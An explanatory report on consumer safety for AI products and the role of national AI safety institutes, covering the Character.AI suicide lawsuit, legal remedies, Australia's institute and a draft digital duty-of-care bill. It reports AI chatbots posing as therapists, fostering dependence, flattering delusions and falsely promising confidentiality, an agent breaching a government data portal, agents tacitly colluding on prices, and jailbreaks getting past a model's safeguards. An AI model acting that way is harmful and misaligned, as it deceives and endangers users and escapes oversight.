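# Consumer safety priorities for AI products and the role of national AI safety institutes

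## What are AI safety institutes, and what is consumer safety for AI products?

An AI safety institute is a national technical public body that studies and tests AI systems for safety, whatever its official name. These institutes are best known for testing the most capable AI models. Consumer safety for AI products concerns whether a chatbot, companion app, talking toy or shopping agent harms the person who uses it. The two fields overlap less than the shared word "safety" suggests, as a lawsuit in Florida shows.

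In April 2023 Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, downloaded Character.AI, an app on which people chat with AI-generated characters. He chatted mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and also with one presented as a licensed therapist. These details come from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), issued at an early stage when the judge had to accept his mother's allegations as true without testing them. She alleges that he was addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew to his bedroom, left the basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after a last exchange with his favourite character. His mother later told a US Senate subcommittee, in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), that the chatbot had never pointed him to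 a human who could help and that the platform had no way to alert an adult.

Several public bodies got involved with the app after Sewell's death. Delaware and other states opened investigations after the family sued, and found possible breaches of consumer protection and privacy law, according to CoastTV's *Attorney General Jennings joins coalition seeking protections in Character.AI bankruptcy case*. The Senate subcommittee held its hearing in September 2025, and a bankruptcy court in Delaware now has to decide what happens to the users' chats. The US government had announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, seven months after Sewell downloaded the app and three months before he died, but the institute had no power over Character.AI or any other product.

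### Technical bodies without regulatory powers

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, trace the model to the United Kingdom. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to concentrate its work on the most advanced models, and in September it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November it turned the taskforce into a permanent body, which the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented as the world's first. The United States announced its own institute the same month and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. Japan followed in February 2024, with an institute housed in an information-technology agency under its economy ministry. (The UK and US bodies have since changed their names.)

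These three make up the "first wave". Each is part of government, relies on technical staff and has a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI. They mainly do frontier evaluation, which means testing the most capable general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, often before release. Evaluators typically test whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

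None of the three institutes received regulatory powers, so they cannot order a company to change a product or take it off the market. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator", that its tests would not designate any system as "safe", and that it would have no responsibility for decisions to release one. A parent could not treat a British test result as a safety certificate, even if the institute had tested the model behind an app on their child's phone.

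Araujo and colleagues see advantages in the arrangement because a small expert body can hire researchers, move fast and avoid the political fights that come with regulating a large industry. They also argue that sector agencies are better placed to handle AI's effects across the economy, while the institute concentrates on the most advanced models. Under that division, a companion app's effect on a teenager seems to fall outside the institute's work. The European Union's AI Office tests general-purpose models much as an institute does, but it also regulates the AI market.

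The British plan did include consumer harms, though. The UK government said its institute would probably test for societal impacts such as psychological effects, privacy harms and manipulation, partly after release and with the help of incident reports. It also suggested a way for the public to report harm from AI systems already in use. These were intentions in a founding document that also covered cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control.

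### The model and the product

A model is the trained system that generates text, images or sound. A consumer AI product is everything a company offers the public for personal use. It includes the model, the instructions the company gives it, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the memory of past conversations and the interface.

Character.AI is an app built on a large language model, a system trained to produce human language. Testing that model alone for weapons knowledge would not assess the app's characters, interface or age rating. Users create characters by entering a name, a description and a definition, and can create "personas" for themselves that affect how the characters respond. The app displays three dots, as if someone were typing. Characters produce "Uhm" and "Heh", and many claim to be real people when a user asks. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages 12 and over.

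The distinction mattered in a Florida lawsuit. The companies argued that Character.AI was not a product under product liability law, and that the constitutional protection of free speech barred the claims. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Judge Conway held the app to be a product where the claims arise from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. The distinction is still easy to blur, and even the court's order uses the name "Character A.I." first for the language model and then for the app.

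The model and the product can also come from different companies. A toy maker may rent a model from an AI developer, and when something goes wrong with the toy, each company can blame the other. *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* explains that one legal question in the Florida case is whether a developer such as Google can be liable as the maker of a component when its language model is part of a larger system.

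A product can also become a companion without being labeled one. In *NC lawmakers urged to hold AI chatbot companies accountable*, Perez Uribe Guinassi reports on a lawsuit alleging that a 13-year-old in North Carolina formed a relationship with Google's general-purpose chatbot Gemini on a laptop from her school and came close to taking her own life. The suit is still before a federal court.

### What can go wrong for the person using it

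AI products can harm consumers by giving dangerous advice. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over chatbots that pretended to be doctors (Engadget, *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*). In a survey by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, 25% of adult chatbot users in Great Britain had used chatbots to look up medical advice (*Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*).

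Emotional dependence is harder to see from outside, because the person affected may be enjoying the product. Sewell wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without his favourite character. In Ofcom's survey, 12% of adult chatbot users had interacted with an AI character, and half of those felt emotionally connected to it. These figures show how many people might be exposed to the risk, but they don't measure harm, because people can feel connected to a character without depending on it.

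Manipulation can happen without anyone intending it. In December 2025, a coalition of US attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. The copy of the letter published by the Iowa Attorney General defines sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. A user who describes a paranoid belief and receives warm agreement has been badly influenced, though nobody at the company set out to deceive him.

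Some harms particularly affect minors, including children who never used the product. In January 2026, California demanded that xAI stop the creation and distribution of sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, days after opening an investigation into such images made with xAI's model Grok (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026).

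In fraud, the criminal is usually the one using the AI system. Scammers on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp use deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio of real people) to draw victims into bogus investments, according to an April 2026 alert in the California Attorney General's *Cybercrime & Technology* (2026). The victim has no contract with the AI company and may not know which company it was.

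The Character.AI bankruptcy is the fullest example of privacy loss. In a test by two consumer groups, a character posing as a therapist wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, 2026). The company is now selling the app, its models and the chat histories of its adult users to a newly formed firm, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. According to the states' objection to the sale, described in Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), the app has more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million whose users gave an age below 18. Some of the chats disclose self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The states also say the purchase contract does not require the buyer to honour privacy policies or deletion requests after the sale closes.

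The company disputes that this is a data sale. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it says that user information moves with the platform so that people keep their accounts, and that no account or data of an under-18 user will go to the buyer. But if the company sorts accounts by the age users entered, the chats of children who claimed to be adults will also go to the buyer. The court has set its hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026.

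The remaining harms have fewer cases on record. Surveillance pricing means setting a person's price using data collected about them. A travel site might charge more to someone whose messages reveal that they have a funeral to attend. California's attorney general began looking into the practice in January 2026. In agentic commerce, AI agents buy and sell on a person's behalf, and the obvious failure is a wrong purchase, such as two nonrefundable tickets when the user asked for one refundable ticket. Consumers International's *Artificial Intelligence* lists agentic AI and privacy as the first two areas in which the worldwide federation of consumer groups is drafting principles. An AI toy exposes a child too young to read a warning to the risks of a chatbot, along with those of any physical object, such as a battery that overheats or a loose part that the child could choke on.

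### The legal tools

Consumer law is much older than chatbots, and nearly every country uses a few of the same legal tools. These tools differ in what they require companies to do and when they take effect.

Complaint and removal is the simplest approach. Someone reports a harmful image, post or service, and a company or an authority takes it down. Removal comes after the harm, though acting quickly can limit the spread. This approach suits an image on a public page better than a private conversation, where there may be nothing to take down and no bystander to complain. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that only the user and the company can see a chat.

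Bans on unfair or misleading conduct cover nearly all trade, including AI. They apply from a company's first day in business, so they can deter misconduct, but authorities normally enforce them after people have been misled. Sewell's mother brought a claim under Florida's version. In a suit described in Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, Kentucky is asking a court to permanently stop the conduct, impose civil penalties and make the company surrender its profits. The advantage of such broad laws is that a state can object to a companion chatbot that passes itself off as a therapist without waiting for a legislature to define companion chatbots.

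Product safety rules aim to prevent harm by setting conditions that a product must meet before people can use it. New York has set such conditions for chatbots in a law in force from 1 January 2027. For anyone under 18 or whose age they have not verified, companies must block features such as pretending to be human and building emotional dependency, as Scary Mommy's *New York's New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* explains. Each violation can cost up to $25,000. The weak point of such rules is checking that companies comply. Belli notes that the main laws on AI testing, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, rely chiefly on companies assessing themselves, and contrasts them with European food law, which covers every stage from farm to sale.

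A recall comes later, when a product is already in people's homes, and aims to prevent further injuries. Owners send back a recalled toy, but recalling a chatbot would presumably mean withdrawing a version or switching off a feature, and there is little law on this. In their December 2025 letter, the attorneys general asked for recall procedures, safety testing and clear warnings, according to the State of Connecticut, but the companies were free to decline.

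A duty of care is a legal obligation to act reasonably to avoid harming others. A digital duty of care requires online services to take reasonably practicable steps to prevent harm to users. The obligation starts before anyone is hurt, continues for as long as the service runs, and covers harmful features that legislators did not foresee. But the standard is vague, and a company may learn what was "reasonable" only when a regulator or court reviews a failure. The size of the penalties also matters. In North Carolina, where a state task force has endorsed chatbot legislation with financial penalties, a duty of care or both, Senator Sydney Batch objected that a $750 fine "is absolutely nothing" to a trillion-dollar company.

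Liability comes last, when an injured person or a bereaved family sues for compensation. The prospect of paying can make companies more careful, and Character.AI barred teenagers from open-ended chats in 2025 while it faced such suits. It settled five cases in 2026, according to RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026). But the family has to find the evidence, and Garcia testified that the company had withheld her son's final messages as trade secrets. The defendant also has to be able to pay. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that Character.AI was, by its own account, losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy. In much of the world, a claimant would struggle even to bring a case, since Consumers International finds that only 20% of countries have laws to ensure that consumer redress covers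 digital technologies.

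## What do the institutes do besides testing frontier models?

In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues sorted the work of the British, American and Japanese institutes into research, standards and cooperation. Testing was part of all three kinds of work. An institute researched how to measure a dangerous capability, turned the results into guidelines for industry, and shared its methods with companies and other governments.

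The institutes took on different amounts of work. By mid-2024 the British institute had published results from its tests of leading models and released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. The American institute had mostly published plans, along with a draft guideline on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development of its own, and planned to draw on evaluations from institutes abroad.

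Some analysts already thought this approach too narrow. Araujo and colleagues report complaints that the institutes neglected matters such as fairness and bias, duplicated the work of existing standards bodies, and were too close to the companies they tested. The first complaint matters most to consumers. A biased shopping assistant, for example, could steer poorer customers towards worse offers.

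The institutes have since moved in different directions. According to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), the UK renamed its body the AI Security Institute in early 2025 to focus on what the government called "the risks AI poses to national security and crime". The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Neither new name suggests much interest in companion apps, although the UK institute's focus on crime could include fraud, which harms many consumers.

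Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and gave it a broader role, which includes tracking harms in everyday life and supporting regulators as well as testing models.

### Monitoring, advice, guidance, grants and public information

Monitoring means tracking how AI products affect people after they go on sale. According to its *About us* page, the Australian AI Safety Institute monitors how Australians use AI and expects to learn how the technology affects families, communities and businesses. It will pass its findings to regulators and policymakers. The UK institute has already published some work of this kind in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which covers persuasion and the use of chatbots for emotional support, alongside chapters on subjects such as cyberattacks and biology.

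This research shows how a population behaves, but to learn about individual cases an institute depends largely on what companies choose to disclose. In June 2026 an AI agent developed by OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The federal government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The UK has no mandatory incident reporting either, which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) counts among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. If a government can wait three months to hear about a breach of its own data portal, an institute is unlikely to hear about a bad conversation on a teenager's phone unless somebody sets up a way to report it.

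Advising ministers has become a more prominent part of the institutes' work. On 29 November 2026 the UK institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, and the institute posted the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read the main conclusion to a parliamentary committee the same day and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

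That is unusual influence for a research body without legal powers, but the passages Burnham quoted were about AI companies using AI to build their next models. It is unclear whether the institute could draw the same attention to emotional dependence or fake therapists.

The institutes' advisory role also does not include making the final decisions. The Commons committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, the institute to supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the ministers' decisions, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee was writing about frontier AI, but its reasoning also applies to consumer products. Researchers can measure how attached users become to a chatbot, but elected politicians should decide how much attachment a company may encourage in a 15-year-old.

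Writing guidance and standards was among the institutes' original functions, and some of the documents are more relevant to consumer products than others. In January 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a second draft of its guidelines on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The guidelines concern what a malicious user might do with a model, so they would be of limited help to a company trying to protect its own customers. Japan's institute published a guide to evaluating AI safety in September 2024 that also covers privacy, fairness and toxic output. In Singapore, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a draft starter kit in 2025 for testing applications built on language models, which is closer to what a maker of chatbots or talking toys would need.

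These documents are mostly voluntary. Araujo and colleagues contrast the light-touch procedures of the US and Japan with those of the EU, where the AI Office's work on standards feeds into regulation. A toy company can ignore an American guideline without breaking any law, whereas a European standard may affect whether its product complies with the AI Act. The UK institute has also been asked to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

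Paying for outside research lets a small institute cover subjects in which it has no specialists. Araujo and colleagues found arrangements ranging from formal agreements with universities and companies to open calls and grant programmes. In October 2024, the UK institute opened a grant scheme for research on AI's wider effects on society, including deepfakes. Australia has so far preferred to commission individual studies, the first of which is relevant to shopping agents.

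Of the institutes' functions, informing the public has produced the least for consumers. The US institute published some of its test results, including its November 2024 findings on a version of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities, its skill in software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. Researchers got past the safeguards with publicly available "jailbreaks", prompts written to make a model answer requests it should refuse. An engineer choosing a model could use that finding more easily than a parent choosing an app.

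Brookings points to an older example that may be more useful. Since 2017 the US standards agency has tested facial recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily, and has ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds, so buyers can compare brands. Brookings proposes that an AI testing body do the same for general-purpose models. For parents, an equivalent would compare companion apps by how they respond to a child in distress. It would depend on companies submitting their apps, and those that expected to do badly would have a reason not to.

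### Australia's institute

The Australian AI Safety Institute aims to analyse and test new AI models and applications, support regulators and other agencies in responding to emerging harms, and shape AI development and international governance in Australia's interests. Because its testing goal covers applications, it can examine finished products as well as the models inside them. However, it says its capabilities research focuses on advanced and frontier models, and the joint tests it lists are of "frontier AI systems".

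The institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, so it is not legally independent of the minister, who is also responsible for the growth of the industry it studies. This arrangement is common (the American and Japanese institutes also belong to economic departments), and it puts the technical staff close to the people who write AI policy. It could become awkward if the institute found a serious fault in a product that the government was eager for Australians to adopt.

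Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, heads Australia's institute. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, she told a forum that she planned to deal with immediate harms to Australians, with attention to the most marginalised and vulnerable people, as well as with frontier risks. Her interests make consumer work more likely, but so far it is only a plan, and the projects that the government lists focus more on frontier AI. Ministers wrote in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* that by July 2026 the institute had begun safety testing of frontier systems, set up research partnerships with CSIRO, the national science agency, and finished a project on the risks of multiple AI agents.

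The institute's work with CSIRO includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Success would help consumers, since an agent that buys the wrong ticket is a small failure of alignment, but the benefit would come through better models and could take years to reach them. The institute also works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and has signed memorandums of understanding with frontier AI companies.

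The Australian government has been vague about whether its AI safety institute would police companies. Its November 2025 announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, promised that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". iTnews' *Labor bets on agency to monitor AI companies* interpreted this as a plan for an industry watchdog, but noted that the government had not explained what the capability would be. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, later told a Senate committee that the institute would give advice and would not be a regulator.

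On 10 November 2026, the government announced that it intends to legislate mandatory protections that would apply to companies developing frontier AI, and to propose a new regulator that can impose penalties. Officials told Information Age that the institute would independently assess the models. Its findings could then lead to enforcement by another body. No draft law exists yet, and the government has not said how it will define a frontier AI company (Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)). A firm that rents a frontier model to run a companion app would probably fall outside the scheme, because the announced duties are for developers of the most sophisticated models.

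#### The budget

Australia's institute has A$29.9 million over four years, an average of about A$7.5 million a year. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that only A$3.5 million of this was for the financial year in which the Senate committee met. She puts the UK institute's budget at $120 million a year, presumably in Australian dollars, which would be about sixteen times Australia's average. Canada's institute has $50 million over five years, roughly the same as Australia's, so the UK's budget is the exception.

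Whether the sum is too small depends on what the institute tries to do. IDM's *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, a critique of the government's plans in July 2026, argues that AI is extremely expensive to test and that the institute cannot do the wide range of things expected of it with so little money. Ayres replied to the senators that the institute was one part of a larger national plan, was still recruiting, and would get stronger over time. It can also borrow expertise from CSIRO and the Signals Directorate, whose staff don't appear in its budget.

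Monitoring harms or commissioning a study costs less than testing frontier models at the level of the UK institute. A small institute might therefore do more for consumers per dollar by studying products already in people's homes than by repeating tests that a much richer partner has run. The Australian institute's duties include both kinds of work, and the government has not published how it splits the money between them.

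#### The Gradient Institute's study of AI agents

The Australian AI Safety Institute released its first publication, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, on 10 August 2026. The Gradient Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Sydney, wrote the report on commission. An agent here is software that uses a language model to plan and carry out actions towards a goal set by a person. In July 2025, before the AI Safety Institute existed, the Gradient Institute wrote a report for the department on agents that work together in a single environment. The new report covers agents that operate across organisations.

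Gradient starts from the premise that a system of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe alone. Pricing is the example closest to consumers. Suppose two shops each let an agent set their prices. One agent raises the price of an item by a dollar, and the other matches the increase instead of undercutting it. Each agent sees that its rival matches increases, and plans another. Shoppers now pay more than they would in a competitive market, though neither shop told its agent to collude and the agents never messaged each other.

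The available remedies depend on who controls the agents, and Gradient distinguishes three situations:

- One organisation runs all the agents, so it can inspect, restrict or stop any of them.
- Several organisations run agents in a shared environment, such as an online marketplace, under agreed rules. They can pool their monitoring data, look for synchronised price changes and halt activity when a pattern looks suspicious.
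- Agents meet on the open web, where nobody is in charge. An organisation can limit what its own agent may do, or have it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards.

A personal shopping agent browsing the web would usually be in the last situation, which has the weakest protection. Checking who is behind an unfamiliar agent would require identity registers and reputation systems that are not yet widely established. A malicious agent can also fool a reputation system by registering several identities that vouch for each other, much as a dishonest seller buys fake reviews. A shopping agent that picked its seller by reputation might then send its owner's money to a fraudster.

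The report provides a framework and a catalogue of risks with matching controls. A competition regulator could use it to decide where to look, but would need other evidence on how often shopping agents collude or how much collusion costs households. Gradient also describes an actual failure, from a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent hallucinated a list of contacts, and another created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The rest concluded that the list had been corrupted and dropped their work to recover it, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed. The case shows how an error can spread among agents, but it involved no sellers or customers.

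#### From research to public guidance

Another government body, the National AI Centre, has the job of turning the institute's findings into practical guidance for businesses, organisations and the public. It published its first piece on the Gradient report the same day. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) advises organisations to evaluate their agents as a system and to agree on safeguards and monitoring with partners before their agents interact. If an agent connects to unknown parties, the organisation should assume that someone might attack or manipulate the agent, and should limit what it can reach.

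This is sensible advice for a company with an IT department. One of her examples, an agent that browses websites for the best price on materials and runs into a pricing bot or something malicious, applies equally to a person shopping for a fridge. But the steps are for the organisation that deploys the agent. Someone who uses a shopping agent at home cannot test how it behaves among other agents. They would need to know simpler things, such as whether to let it pay without asking and whom to complain to when it buys the wrong item. The centre has promised more guidance on agents, also about what organisations can do.

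The arrangement also relies heavily on one outside organisation. The Gradient Institute says that in 2025 it helped shape 80% of the Australian government's AI guides for industry and took part in three testing exercises with institutes abroad. The department presumably keeps hiring it for its expertise. But when the same small team contributes to the research, the tests and the guides, a mistake in its thinking may go unnoticed for longer.

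### How the other institutes compare

The table compares Australia's institute with seven others. The entries marked 2024 are mostly from Araujo and colleagues and may be out of date, particularly for the US, where the administration has since changed.

| Institute | Parent body | Budget and staff | Legal powers | Work closest to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million over four years; recruiting in 2026 | None; would assess models for a planned regulator | Report on interacting AI agents, including price collusion (August 2026) |
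| UK | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its website | $120 million a year, presumably Australian dollars (2026); dozens of researchers (2024) | None | Report covering persuasion and emotional use of chatbots (December 2025) |
| US | National Institute of Standards and Technology, Department of Commerce | $10 million for 2024/2025; around a dozen staff (2024) | None (2024) | Published test of a model's safeguards (November 2024) |
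| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years | None | No public output by October 2024 |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Unclear (2024) | None (2024) | Guide to evaluating AI safety (September 2024) |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | $37 million in set-up funding (2022) | None | Research; the draft kit for testing applications came from a separate authority (2025) |
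| France | A grouping of existing public bodies since January 2025 | Unclear (2024) | None | Evaluations, with research and innovation (stated work, 2024) |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | €46.5 million in set-up funding (2024) | Regulates AI under the AI Act | Codes of practice for AI companies |

The UK entry may need correcting soon. At the end of November 2026, the institute's website still listed the science department as its parent. But a September letter from the chair of a Commons committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), places the minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

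The EU AI Office is the hardest to compare because its budget covers regulation as well as testing. Among the others, bigger budgets don't closely correspond to more consumer work. The UK institute has by far the largest known annual budget and has published research on emotional use, but within its first year Australia's much smaller institute produced a study directly relevant to shopping.

After Araujo and colleagues made their count, South Korea opened an institute in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute, and India announced one in January 2025 that would work through universities and other partners. Araujo and colleagues had suggested that a second wave of institutes might give more weight to innovation and the benefits of AI, which could appeal to developing countries. They noted that the discussion in India was largely about health, education and agriculture.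 An institute with those interests would encounter consumer harms through its work in those fields, for example when a farmer relies on a chatbot's advice about pesticide or a patient uses one because the nearest doctor is hours away.

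## How did Australia set its AI consumer safety priorities?

The Australian government published a list of AI consumer safety priorities in July 2026, and four months later Parliament passed a law on the first item. In 2024 the government had planned binding rules for high-risk AI across the economy. It then dropped them in favour of existing laws, before returning to legislation in 2026.

### From mandatory guardrails to existing laws

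In 2024, Australia planned mandatory "guardrails" for settings where AI can seriously affect people's lives. Companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them would have had basic obligations of fairness, accountability and transparency. For example, a lender that used AI to screen applicants might have had to tell them so and check the system for bias.

Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, says the plan for AI guardrails followed two and a half years of public consultation and expert advice, which found existing laws inadequate for the risks of AI. Ed Husic led the work as minister for industry and science, and it stalled when Tim Ayres replaced him in May 2025. The government later abandoned the guardrails with almost no explanation. In February 2026, it also scrapped an advisory body of AI experts that it had spent 15 months and A$200,000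 setting up.

Meanwhile, two official bodies had given the government reasons not to introduce AI-specific rules. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended against mandatory guardrails. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) reports that the Commission preferred laws that apply to any technology because AI-specific rules might discourage innovation. In October Treasury reported that the Australian Consumer Law, the national fair trading statute, was basically fit to deal with AI.

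Treasury's view that the law is broadly fit for AI is reasonable for many consumer harms. For example, bans on misleading conduct already cover a chatbot that poses as a therapist. But the law can still have gaps. Surveillance pricing is harder to cover because the shop might not deceive anyone. Each customer sees a true price but doesn't know that others may see a lower one.

The National AI Plan then made reliance on existing laws official policy. It focused on investment and building the country's AI capability, and the government set up the AI Safety Institute alongside it. Fraser complains that the government never acknowledged the contradiction with its earlier position. He has a point, although the guardrails consultation covered high-risk AI throughout the economy, while Treasury looked only at consumer law.

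### The announcements of July 2026

On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI, which he expected to become law early in 2027. White & Case interpreted the announcement as a reversal of Australia's voluntary approach. But his *AI in Australia's interests* is mostly about large data centres, which would have to pay for their own new power supply, cover the full cost of connecting to the grid and use water efficiently. It also promises artists control over whether companies train AI on their work. The standards might affect household electricity bills, but they would do little about the chatbots children use on their phones.

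The same release announced an Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department, effective that day, to speed up the standards. The release had one sentence on consumer safety, a promise that the government would outline its priorities "in coming weeks".

The Australian Government announced its AI consumer safety priorities on 20 July in a joint release from six ministers. It set out five streams of work and named a minister to lead each.

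| Stream | Lead minister | What the ministers promised |
|---|---|---|
| Digital duty of care | Anika Wells, communications | A law that makes AI companies build in safety by design |
| Privacy | Michelle Rowland, Attorney-General | Consultation on a second round of privacy reform |
| Workplace safety | Amanda Rishworth, employment | Work through a forum of government, employers and unions |
| Consumer law | Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister with responsibility for competition | A look at options on risks such as surveillance pricing and agentic commerce |
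| Automated decisions in government | Michelle Rowland, Attorney-General | A framework for federal agencies |

The AI Safety Institute leads none of the five streams, and the release gives it no task in any of them. Ayres, the minister responsible for the institute, signed the release but leads no stream. The ministers said the priorities "build on" the institute. It could still advise the lead ministers, though they belong to other departments.

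The ministers also cited no data on harm, such as numbers of complaints, injuries or financial losses, and did not explain why these five subjects came ahead of AI-assisted fraud, dangerous medical advice or talking toys. They did say the list was not exhaustive. It does not show whether anyone had compared, for example, Australians' losses from surveillance pricing with their losses from deepfake scams. The history of the five streams suggests that ministers listed work their departments were already doing.

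Two of the five priorities are not about consumer products. Employees don't buy the monitoring software their boss installs, and people can't take a benefit claim elsewhere if an agency's computer rejects it. Both groups may need protection, but a different kind from what makes a companion app safer. The ministers titled the list "AI Consumer safety priorities" but more accurately called it "AI safety priorities" in the text.

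### The draft Digital Duty of Care Bill

Work on the first stream was well advanced before the list existed. The Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) records that the government committed to a digital duty of care in late 2024 and was drafting the legislation by May 2026. The idea came from the Rickard Review, an independent review of the Online Safety Act 2021.

*Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (Office of Impact Analysis, 2026) sets out the review's reasoning. Australia's existing rules focused on removing harmful material after it appeared, backed by industry codes and some unenforceable expectations. The review found that this approach no longer matched the scale of the harm. Online services earn more when people stay longer, so companies have little commercial reason to remove features that keep them hooked. The review wanted the law to give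 companies a reason to do so. It also expected a duty that doesn't name particular technologies to go out of date more slowly. This stream therefore rests on an official inquiry, but the inquiry covered online harm in general, with AI as one part of it.

The Australian Government published the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* on 8 September 2026 as an exposure draft, a version released for comment before a bill goes to Parliament. The public had two weeks to respond.

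#### Who and what the draft covered

The draft applied to nine kinds of online service, including social media, messaging, search engines, app stores, web hosting and ordinary websites. Eight were already in the Online Safety Act. The new one covered services that let users generate material with AI and share it through one of the other eight.

The word "and" matters because people generally don't share what they say to a companion chatbot, so a company might argue that an app without a sharing function falls outside the new category. The duty would probably still apply. A legal briefing on Mondaq (2026) notes that the older category for websites and apps already includes many AI services, and it treats AI chatbots as covered. A talking toy might be covered in a different way, since the draft also included suppliers of equipment used with online services.

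The duty fell on whoever provides the service and on anyone with day-to-day control of it, which could include a parent company. A developer that only rents its model to the maker of a companion app would probably have neither role, so the draft left responsibility mainly with the firm that sells the finished product.

Services had to provide a "safe online environment", and the draft gave that phrase a different meaning for different ages:

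- Everyone in Australia should have protection from "seriously harmful" material and conduct, such as child sexual abuse material, threats of violence, support for terrorism and encouragement of suicide or self-harm.
- Children should also have protection from pornography, bullying, encouragement of eating disorders and anything else that could seriously harm a child, as well as from harms linked to how a service is designed.
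- On social media, certain features must not operate for children under 16. These include endless feeds, counts of views or followers, and recommendations based on the user's account.

This scheme fits social media better than chatbots. None of the design features named in the draft is typical of companion apps, which appeal to users through a character that remembers them, agrees with them and is always available. The list was open-ended, so the protection for children could also cover the features of companion apps, and the Mondaq briefing gives addictive features in AI chatbots as an example.

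The draft gave adults less protection. Its list of serious harms left out emotional dependence, false medical advice and financial loss. Companies would have had to stop their chatbots from encouraging adults to kill themselves, but not from making them emotionally dependent. Consumer law would have covered a shopping agent's mistakes, such as buying the wrong fridge.

There was an exception for lawful private communications "solely between consenting adults". It presumably doesn't cover conversations with a chatbot, because a chatbot isn't a person.

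#### The "reasonably practicable" test

A company had to ensure a safe environment "so far as is reasonably practicable", a test that the drafters took from Australian workplace safety law, but it did not have to prevent all harm. Suppose that a companion app has many teenage users, and that some of them talk to its characters about self-harm. The company would have to consider how likely harm is and how bad it could be, which in this case includes death. It would be responsible for what it ought reasonably to know as well as what it does know. After the lawsuits in the United States, it would struggle to claim that it was unaware of the risk.

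The company next considers remedies. A filter that detects talk of suicide and refers the user to a crisis service is available and suits the problem. The company can weigh the cost, including whether it is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk, only after assessing the risk and the remedies. It must weigh privacy in the same way. Hiring staff to read every teenager's chats might fail on privacy grounds, while automatic detection inside the app might pass. The government added the privacy requirement, which the Rickard Review had not recommended.

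According to Mondaq, a company would be liable for failures in its systems, not for each harmful message that gets through. This makes sense for language models, whose replies vary even when the user types the same words. It also means that a child could be harmed without the company breaking the law, if its safeguards were sound.

#### Risk assessments and enforcement

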